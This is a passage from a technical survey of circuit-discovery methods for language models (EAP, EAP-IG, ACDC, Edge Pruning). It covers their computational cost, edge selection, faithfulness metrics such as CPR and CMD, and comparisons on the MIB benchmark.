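Blending node outputs takes more computation in deeper models, because each layer of heads and each MLP needs its own set of runs. Mueller and colleagues still ran both forms of EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B for their benchmark. They ran exact edge patching only on GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two smallest of their four pretrained models, and they used fewer examples even for those.

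### Quadratic growth, not exponential

ACDC tests each edge once, so its forward passes grow in proportion to the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 6.7 times as many writing nodes as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many edges, close to the square of 6.7. Syed and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this is wrong. If the passes doubled with every added node, GPT-2 small alone would need about 10⁴⁷.

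Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) make a similar mistake in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. They write that models have exponentially more edges than nodes, although they later give the correct quadratic relation. They may have confused edges with paths, whose number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Exact patching of every edge takes roughly 3,000 times as much arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2 small, because the number of edges grows quadratically with the number of components and each forward pass takes around 60 times as much arithmetic. The arithmetic for EAP's passes increases only by the factor of 60.

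### One matrix product for all edges

Since all edges into an input share one gradient, EAP can compute every score by combining the output differences with the gradients in a single step. Let D be a matrix with one row for each sending node, containing z′ᵤ − zᵤ, and let G be a matrix with one row for each input, containing ∇ᵥM. All the scores are then entries of

S = D Gᵀ.

For example, suppose two nodes have output differences of (−2, 1) and (0, 3), and two later inputs have gradients of (0.3, 0.1) and (0, −0.2). The product is

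| Sending node | Score into first input | Score into second input |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (−2, 1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Difference (0, 3) | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Zhang and colleagues note in *Beyond Patching* that the number of passes in EAP and EAP-IG does not depend on the number of edges. The arithmetic in the matrix product does grow with the number of edges, because each edge takes one multiplication per dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the total for all edges is about 25 million multiplications per token. This is about a fifth of the work of a forward pass, which uses each of the model's weights roughly once per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the total is 6.5 billion per token, about four-fifths of a forward pass, and twice that if the program also multiplies pairs in which the sending node comes after the receiving one. But graphics processors compute large matrix products very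 efficiently, so this step still takes far less time than patching edges one by one.

### Memory

A normal forward pass keeps only the running total in the residual stream, but EAP needs each node's output separately. In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes each write 768 numbers per token, and a 32-bit number takes 4 bytes:

157 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.48 MB per token.

A batch of 1,500 tokens, or about 94 IOI sentences, takes 0.72 GB. Llama-3.1-8B normally uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each:

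1,057 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.7 MB per token.

The same batch then takes 13 GB, not much less than the 16 GB that the model's weights occupy.

These figures are for one set of outputs. A program can store only one set by subtracting each clean output from the stored corrupted output as it computes it. It can also multiply each gradient by the stored differences as soon as the backward pass produces it, then discard it. A simpler program that keeps all 3,105 gradients of Llama-3.1-8B needs another 25 MB per token. In either case, the backward pass also needs intermediate values from the forward pass, as in training.

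EAP-IG need not use more memory than EAP. The program can add each step's scores to a running total, but it must then compute the matrix product five times. If it averages the gradients first, it needs only one product but must store the averages.

Measured memory can be much higher. Haider and colleagues report a peak of 72.8 GB for EAP on GPT-2 small, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method of training a mask to select edges. They attribute EAP's figure to loading the whole dataset as a single batch. The node outputs for their 200 IOI training examples would take only about 1.5 GB at 16 tokens each, so most of the 72.8 GB must come from other values the program kept. Because EAP averages its scores over prompts, splitting the dataset into 20 batches would give the same scores and reduce this memory to about a twentieth.

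The comparison is therefore not good evidence that EAP inherently needs more memory than Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that Edge Pruning needs more memory than EAP, especially for large models, and they used 32 H100 GPUs to run it on CodeLlama-13B.

### Faster programs for the same method

The original ACDC program patches edges through hooks, small functions that intercept values inside the model. AutoCircuit, Miller and colleagues' software, instead gives every edge a mask value μ and feeds node v the input

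hᵥ + Σᵤ μᵤᵥ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ),

where hᵥ and zᵤ come from the current run. An edge with μ = 0 keeps its current value, and an edge with μ = 1 carries its corrupted value. One matrix operation handles all the edges into v, so patching thousands of edges takes no longer than patching one.

AutoCircuit was much faster than the original program when both ran ACDC on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. Its running time stayed the same when the number of patched edges changed, while the original program's time varied greatly. The test does not isolate the benefit of masks, because AutoCircuit also does not rerun layers that a patch cannot affect. An edge into layer 8, for example, cannot change layers 0 to 7. Most edges in GPT-2 small end in later layers, so AutoCircuit reruns a little over four of the twelve layers for the average patch.

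Masks provide another way to compute EAP scores. When every mask is zero, the derivative of M with respect to μᵤᵥ is (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM, the edge's EAP score. An ordinary backward pass to the masks therefore produces all the scores.

Another way to save time is to make each pass faster. *PAHQ* (2025) describes a version of ACDC that runs the model in mixed numerical precision. On IOI, it took 22 minutes and 5 GB of memory, compared with about 3.5 hours and 33 GB for Edge Pruning on the same type of GPU. Edge Pruning matched the full model's output more closely when it had enough training steps. Lower precision does not reduce the number of passes, so this version of ACDC would still need about 1.6 million for Llama-3.1-8B.

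Reported times for EAP also vary widely. For 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small on an H100, Bhaskar and colleagues measured 21 seconds, while *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports 4 seconds. This fivefold difference is larger than the usual difference between EAP and EAP-IG.

Zhang and Wang timed several edge-scoring methods on 100 examples, using an L40S GPU:

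| Method | GPT-2 small, 32,491 edges | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 179,749 edges |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.6 s | 5.9 s |
| EAP-IG | 4.9 s | – |
| Second-order correction, one step | 5.8 s | 6.1 s |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 4.5 s | 8.8 s |

EAP took 3.7 times as long on Qwen2.5-0.5B as on GPT-2 small. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 5.5 times as many edges and about four times as many parameters. In GPT-2 small, five correction steps took less time than one, although they require more arithmetic, so differences of a second or two probably reflect program overhead. Testing the resulting circuits at ten sizes took another 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method produced the scores.

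### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections at equal compute

Zhang and Wang also compared their second-order correction with integrated gradients using equal computation, but for attention heads rather than edges. They used per-head integrated gradients, which moves one head's output from its clean to its corrupted value while the other heads stay clean. They measured computation in backward passes per head, so five correction steps and ten integrated-gradient steps both counted as 10 passes.

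With this much computation, the two methods did not differ significantly on seven of nine combinations of model and task. The correction was slightly better on the other two, with an error of 2.97% compared with 3.30% on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 2.94% compared with 3.16% on IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Zhang and Wang also report that the correction can match integrated gradients with 3.5 times less compute, but their comparison on IOI in Pythia-410M does not show that the correction is more efficient. The correction had an error of 18.0% with 10 units of compute, while integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 units and 18.5% with 35. More steps should bring per-head integrated gradients closer to the exact effect, but the error did not fall, so much of it probably has a cause other than too few steps.

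One proposal for saving compute is to correct only the heads that a reliability score flags. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the compute. However, the score contains δᵀHδ, and the one-step correction is half that quantity, so computing the score for every head already includes the work of applying the one-step correction to every head. Flagging can save time only if the flagged heads then receive the multi-step correction, which takes more compute.

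Per-head integrated gradients takes too much computation to be practical for larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so running ten steps for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task at this scale, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

They explain the difference by noting that two backward passes can compute the correction for all heads together. But if all heads change at once, the result for head i is

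½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, for all other heads j.

Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching head i alone. The rest measures interactions with other heads, and removing it requires more computation. Two backward passes on each of 50 to 200 prompts should take minutes rather than hours, so the reported times probably include separate runs for each head or the exact patches used for comparison.

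The estimate of 25 GPU-days does not apply to EAP-IG, as Zhang and Wang note. EAP-IG blends the whole input at once and scores every edge from the same runs. With five steps, it needs five backward passes per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, while per-head integrated gradients with ten steps needs about 2,000 times as many. EAP-IG needs less computation because it does not isolate the effect of each head.

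### Using EAP to narrow the search

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a fast method such as EAP could narrow the search before Edge Pruning. Gu and colleagues tested this combination and called it hybrid attribution and pruning (HAP). HAP scores every edge with EAP, removes those with very low scores, and trains the Edge Pruning mask on the edges that remain.

They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that left out about 94% of the edges:

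| Method | Time | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 3.13 | – |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| HAP | 1,579 s | 3.42 | 0.188 |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produced a circuit of similar quality. Training the mask still took nearly all of that time.

When EAP alone selected a small circuit, it missed some of the S-Inhibition Heads because their edges had low scores. HAP kept all four because its first stage used a low threshold. Edge Pruning could then evaluate them together with the other remaining edges.

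Like the earlier combination of EAP and ACDC, HAP cannot recover an edge that EAP removes. Gu and colleagues tested HAP on only one task and one small model, and did not optimise the threshold. The 46% saving may not carry over to larger models, where a faster method would be most useful.

### Small models, large models and many prompts

For a model the size of GPT-2 small, EAP-IG takes seconds, so there is little reason to use plain EAP just to save time. Exact patching is also feasible. ACDC took Bhaskar and colleagues 5.2 hours on one H100 for 200 prompts, and measuring every edge's exact effect requires about as many passes as ACDC.

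For an 8-billion-parameter model running 20 forward passes a second, patching every edge exactly would take 22 hours for a single pair of prompts. Scoring all edges with EAP-IG and then measuring only the top 1,000 exactly would take about 83 minutes for 100 pairs. Memory limits the batch size, so long prompts have to be run in small batches. Once the weights of Llama-3.1-8B are loaded, an 80 GB GPU has room for the node outputs of at most 7,400 tokens, and fewer in practice because the backward pass also needs memory.

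EAP's running time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so it can lose its speed advantage when there are many. In Bhaskar and colleagues' test, EAP took 12,260 seconds for 100,000 IOI prompts, while Edge Pruning took 3,042 seconds. Edge Pruning took hardly longer than it did for 200 prompts because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. At those speeds, Edge Pruning is faster above about 25,000 prompts, although a more efficient EAP program would raise that number. The extra prompts also did not improve EAP's circuits. Their KL divergence from the full model was 3.47 with 200 prompts and 3.78 with 100,000, so a random sample of a few hundred would have worked at least as well.

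## From edge scores to a circuit, and the test of faithfulness

To turn 32,491 edge scores into a circuit, a researcher has to decide which edges to keep and then test whether those edges alone reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Choosing a connected set of edges

The simplest rule is to keep the n edges with the highest scores. Ranking by absolute score keeps strong edges whether they support or oppose the preference, while ranking by signed score takes the strongest supporting edges first.

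Neither ranking guarantees that the chosen edges connect. When a researcher tests a circuit, every edge outside it carries its corrupted value, so a head with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input, and keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. A node with no outgoing edges in the circuit cannot affect the logits. Hanna and colleagues therefore remove both kinds of node along with their edges, and repeat this until every remaining node has an input and an output.

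Pruning can remove a whole circuit. Suppose a tiny model has two heads, A and B, with these absolute scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Embedding to A | 0.05 |
| Embedding to B | 0.50 |
| A to output | 0.60 |
| B to output | 0.02 |

The top two edges run from head A to the output and from the embedding to head B. If only these are kept, head A has no input and head B has no output, so pruning removes both edges.

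Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with a greedy search that works backwards:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the final output.
2. Find all unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the one with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

In the example, the search adds the edge from A to the output and then the edge from the embedding to A, which form a complete path. Every node it adds has a route to the output but may still lack an input. If the edge from B to the output scored 0.10, the search would add it second, and pruning would again remove both heads. Searching forwards from the embedding would guarantee that every node has an input, but some nodes might lack an output. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected circuit is NP-hard, which would mean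 that no known algorithm does it efficiently on large graphs.

Greedy search produced more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges, but with both methods, EAP's circuits contained many heads with no incoming edges. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges, even when greedy search selected the edges, because these circuits contained no complete path from the embedding to the output.

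### Measuring faithfulness

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and give each node v the input

Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ],

where iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge (u, v) is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Here zᵤ is u's output in the current run. It can differ from u's ordinary clean output, because u may itself have received some corrupted inputs. Keeping every edge gives the ordinary clean run, and keeping none gives the corrupted run.

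Faithfulness places the circuit's metric on a scale between these two extremes:

f(C) = [M(C) − M(∅)] / [M(full model) − M(∅)],

where M(∅) is the metric with no edges kept. On Hanna and colleagues' IOI prompts, the average logit difference was 3.80 for the full model and 0.03 on corrupted prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.30 would have a faithfulness of (2.30 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.60. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, and can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the corrupted run.

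The same faithfulness score can mean different things on different tasks. The table gives the faithfulness of a circuit with no preference and the value of M needed to reach Hanna and colleagues' target of 0.85, both calculated from their averages for GPT-2 small.

| Task | M, full model | M, corrupted | Faithfulness if M = 0 | M needed for 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 3.23 |
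| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Capital–Country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 | 4.19 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

On gender bias, a circuit that favours neither pronoun has a faithfulness of 0.79, because the corrupted prompt strongly favours the opposite pronoun. A circuit can reach 0.85 with less than a third of the model's original preference. M itself is therefore worth reporting alongside faithfulness when the corrupted prompt reverses the preference.

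### How the ablation changes the result

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the faithfulness of a fixed circuit depends heavily on how researchers measure it. They tested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and expressed its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The original figure was 87%, but other reasonable procedures gave results above 100% or below 0%.

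Ablating edges gave much higher percentages than ablating nodes. Using corrupted activations instead of averages lowered the percentage. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at positions outside those the circuit specifies, also lowered it. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges and respects token positions, and its median was well over 100%.

The faithfulness percentage also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the alternative gives substantially higher figures for their circuit.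 Miller and colleagues also found that results varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit fails to match the model on many prompts.

Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the circuit has to do. Conmy and colleagues had found that ACDC recovered the circuits of two tiny compiled transformers when it replaced activations with zeros, but not when it replaced them with corrupted activations. In one of these models, an edge from the embedding to an attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, while giving it a corrupted value changes nothing, so the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under corrupted activations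 as the correct answer, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only once the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation can include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps that mechanism working, so the circuit need not include it. Either choice is acceptable, but faithfulness scores from the two are not comparable.

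### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness also depends on circuit size, since adding more edges usually brings a circuit closer to the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore evaluate a scoring method on a series of circuits. Write f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges. Their two summaries are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The researchers approximate the curve by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and joining the points with straight lines. The table applies this calculation to four hypothetical curves.

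| Faithfulness at each size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 0.2%, then 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 up to 5%, then 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0 up to 5%, 1.2 from 10% to 50%, then 1 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| 0 up to 50%, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

CPR suits finding the parts of a model that help produce a behaviour, so Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score when using it. For CMD they rank edges by absolute score, because CMD suits explaining everything the model does on the task, including the effects of parts that work against the preferred output.

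Suppose M is 0 in a corrupted run, supporting edges raise it by 5, and opposing edges lower it by 1.2, so the full model's M is 3.8. A circuit of only the supporting edges has a faithfulness of 5 / 3.8 = 1.32. The extra 0.32 improves its CPR score but worsens its CMD score. The circuit makes the right name about 148 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with about 45 times in the full model. Explaining this difference requires the opposing edges, such as those from IOI's Negative Name Mover Heads. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score, even though a circuit of only supporting edges would perform the task better.

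However, a perfect CMD does not prove that a circuit is complete. If the circuit also left out supporting edges that add 1.2 to M, its M would be 3.8 again and its faithfulness exactly 1. Wang and colleagues checked for such omissions by making the same further ablations in the circuit and the model, which should still behave alike if nothing important is missing. Hanna and colleagues consider this test demanding to run and find it unclear how to choose sensible random ablations.

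### The weight of large circuits

CPR and CMD give little weight to the small circuits that researchers hope to interpret. Hanna and colleagues, for example, were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges. With the ten sizes above, the circuit with 50% of the edges has a weight of 0.4, while all circuits with 1% or less have a combined weight of 0.014. A method whose circuits fail completely at every size up to 5% can still score 0.93 on CPR.

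Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that even a random ordering of edges gets a CPR of about 0.25. The largest circuit is always the whole model, which has a faithfulness of 1 regardless of edge order. If faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 at 50% of the edges to 1 at 100%, the area under the line is 0.25. Mueller and colleagues' random circuits scored between 0.25 and 0.32. The second objection is that faithfulness has no upper limit, so scores above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset low scores at others.

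Both problems can change which method appears better. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings of attention heads, not edges, for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The other recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, and then overshoots, yet it has the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06).

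Several newer measures address these problems:

- The circuit recognition score from *Slaying the Hydra* limits faithfulness to 1 and averages it over the logarithm of circuit size, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. It prefers the early ranking, by 0.76 to 0.59.
- Compactness, from *Matryoshka Attribution*, also uses a logarithmic scale, but replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the clean answer above the corrupted one. This removes overshoot but ignores how strong the preference is.
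- *Query Circuits* (2025) replaces f with 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). Faithfulness values of 0.8 and 1.2 both become 0.8, and anything below 0 or above 2 becomes 0.

The circuit recognition score does not penalise overshoot, so a circuit that leaves out every opposing edge can still get the maximum score. The score therefore cannot replace CMD when the aim is to describe the whole mechanism.

Another way to judge a single circuit is to compare it with random sets of the same number of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with 100 random sets for each of their 75 circuits in Pythia models, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. This check is useful but easy to pass, because a small random set of edges is unlikely to contain a complete path from the embedding to the output.

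### Selecting better edges from the same scores

Most research has tried to improve the scores, but the selection rule can also be improved. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how they built circuits from them, in three ways.

Bootstrapping removes edges whose direction of effect is uncertain. The researchers draw ten random samples of prompts, with replacement, and score every edge on each. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores supported the preference in some samples and opposed it in others. An edge stays only if the interval

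μ ± 1.96 σ / √10

lies entirely beyond a threshold on one side, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its ten scores. This is more lenient than an ordinary 95% interval. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow.

The positive–negative ratio sets a minimum share of supporting edges. With a budget of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the method first selects the 60 strongest supporting edges, then the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. Nikankin and colleagues introduced the ratio because ranking by absolute score alone can select too many opposing edges.

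Integer linear programming replaces the greedy search. It looks for the set of edges with the highest total score within the budget, while requiring every node in the circuit to have an input and an output. In the tiny model with heads A and B, it would find the path from the embedding through A to the output even when B's edge to the output scores 0.10, which causes the greedy search to go wrong.

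The researchers combined integer programming with the ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. The table compares these combinations with greedy selection on the public test sets. MCQA contains multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
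| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MCQA | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC (Easy) | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each combination improved four of the six results, mostly by very little. The largest gain was 11%, in CPR for Qwen2.5 on IOI. Gemma's CPR values above 5 require circuits with several times the full model's logit difference, which shows how much overshoot CPR allows.

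The benefit of each change depends on the measure. On the validation sets, bootstrapping alone raised CPR in all six cases, but it worsened CMD for Qwen2.5 on IOI from 0.025 to 0.285. A version with all three changes also failed clearly in one case on the private test sets. Its CMD for Llama-3.1-8B on MCQA was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with the standard selection (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

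Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but these circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the scores do not match the edges' true importance closely enough. Even perfect scores for individual edges would not solve the problem, because adding them assumes that each edge's effect does not depend on which other edges are ablated.

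### Isolated effects and joint ablation

In the saturated toy example, where M = min(a + b, 1), the exact effects of a and b add up to −0.5, but corrupting both edges together changes M by −1. The remaining −0.5 comes from the interaction between the two edges.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general rule for sets of components, and the same algebra applies to edges:

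joint effect = sum of individual effects + sum of interactions.

Each group of two or more edges has one possible interaction. Ten edges have ten individual effects but 1,013 possible interactions, so measuring every interaction is impossible for a circuit of substantial size.

Interactions can make the joint effect larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects. If a and b were both 1.5, either one could keep M at 1 without the other. Each would have an exact effect of 0, although corrupting both would still lower M by 1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness of experiments that change one part at a time. They can completely miss causes that are each sufficient alone. The sum overstates the joint effect when two edges form a chain that carries the only useful signal. Corrupting either edge or both lowers M by 1, but the individual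 effects add up to −2.

Large interactions also occur in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, replacing their outputs with those from sentences with three different names:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

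Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit's heads. The other 118 heads push the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is ablated. A score from an otherwise clean run cannot show this reversal. The experiment ablated whole heads, but the same problem could arise with edges because they interact through the same non-linear computations.

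A faithfulness test ablates all the edges outside the circuit at once, often more than 95% of the graph, but EAP computes its gradients on a run with no ablated edges. EAP-IG changes many signals together, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that patching the excluded edges moves the model off the path along which EAP-IG computed its scores. Edge scores are therefore best used to propose a circuit, which the researcher then has to test as a whole.

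### Overlap is not faithfulness

Researchers often compare circuits by counting the nodes or edges they share, since this requires no further runs of the model. Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts faithfulness. For each of several tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found in GPT-2 small with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of shared nodes by the number of nodes that appear in at least one of the two, and did the same for edges. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks.

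Across all pairs, node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 and edge overlap at 0.83. But much of this correlation comes from circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything, and overlap was a poor guide between those extremes. The circuits for Capital–Country and Hypernymy had a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for two versions of Greater-Than had a similar overlap of 0.64 and worked well on each other's tasks.

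A single overlap figure cannot explain both 0.61 and 0.2, because it is the same in both directions. The Hypernymy circuit is also much larger, so it is more likely to contain the parts used in another task. Hanna and colleagues tried a directional measure, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains, but it overestimated the similarity of several pairs of tasks.

Overlap can also mislead within one task. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent Greater-Than circuit reached 0.51. Overlap counts every node or edge equally, but a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because it lacks one essential connection, such as the edge from the embedding to the layer 0 MLP.

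## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Faithfulness depends on the model, the prompts, the ablation and the circuit size, so comparing results across papers with different set-ups rarely shows which method is better. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to hold these conditions fixed. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits.

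### Models, tasks and test sets

MIB tests GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each only on tasks it can do reasonably well. For example, GPT-2 small is tested only on IOI because it answers just 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

| Task | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Models | Prompts in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | A third name replaces the repeated name | All four | 1,000 |
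| Two-digit addition and subtraction | The two numbers | Llama | 1,000 per operation |
| MCQA (colours of objects) | The order or the labels of the answers | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 50 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | The order or the labels of the answers | Gemma, Llama | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge (harder questions) | The order or the labels of the answers | Llama | 586 |

Each clean prompt comes with fixed corrupted prompts, so no method can gain an advantage by using more convenient pairs. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload edge scores or finished circuits to be evaluated on a private test set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data.

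Nobody knows the true circuits of the pretrained models, so MIB adds a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a simplified IOI circuit. They can check the edge ranking directly against this known circuit using the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

### EAP and EAP-IG

The benchmark includes both forms of EAP-IG, one that blends the two inputs and one that blends the outputs of individual nodes. The table gives results on the public test set. The first four columns show CMD (lower is better), and the last shows the AUC on the known circuit (higher is better).

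| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Llama, ARC Challenge | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending node outputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
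| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but its lead over EAP on CMD is small. Across the eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP 0.075 (lower is better). Without Qwen on IOI, EAP would be slightly ahead, with an average of 0.068 against 0.073 for EAP-IG.

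EAP-IG's lead is much clearer on CPR, as in the earlier comparison with GIM. For Qwen on IOI, EAP's CPR of 0.26 is no better than random scores achieve. EAP-IG is therefore the safer choice, although EAP often works about as well when the aim is to match the full model.

Some differences between methods are no larger than the differences between test sets. For Llama on ARC Easy, EAP and EAP-IG tied at 0.11 on the public set, but EAP scored 0.20 and EAP-IG 0.10 on the private one. For Qwen on MCQA, where each test set has only 50 questions, EAP's CMD was 0.07 on the public set and 0.12 on the private one.

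The comparison also includes information flow routes, a method that uses neither gradients nor corrupted prompts. It scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's whole input. For Llama on IOI, the method had a CMD of 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random scores. Evidently, an edge can contribute a lot to a node's input without mattering to the choice between two names.

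### When exact effects give a worse circuit

Exact edge patching ranked first on IOI in GPT-2 small but did badly in Qwen, even though it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and it measures the effect of each edge separately, whereas a circuit test ablates many edges together.

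The second reason doesn't easily explain the result for Qwen on IOI. EAP estimates the same isolated effects, yet it scored 0.15 and exact patching scored 0.49. Too few examples could explain that gap, but not exact patching's AUC of 0.28 on the known circuit. Noisy measurements would pull the AUC towards 0.5. An AUC of 0.28 means that exact patching usually ranked circuit edges below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, almost the same as EAP's AUC.

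Later tests on whole nodes also show that measuring effects exactly does not guarantee the best ranking. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues patched every attention head and MLP layer in MIB's models. Exact patching in a clean run had an average CPR of 1.15 on the validation set, compared with 1.30 for ten-step integrated gradients. Patching clean values into a corrupted run averaged only 0.28, close to the score of a random ranking. Restoring one node has little effect if the other nodes it needs are still corrupted.

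The gradient methods also rank differently on the known circuit. Blending node outputs scored 0.81 and EAP scored 0.73. EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 0.02 below EAP, a gap too small to mean much for a single tiny model. Still, the result shows that EAP-IG's advantage in faithfulness need not come from identifying more of the true edges.
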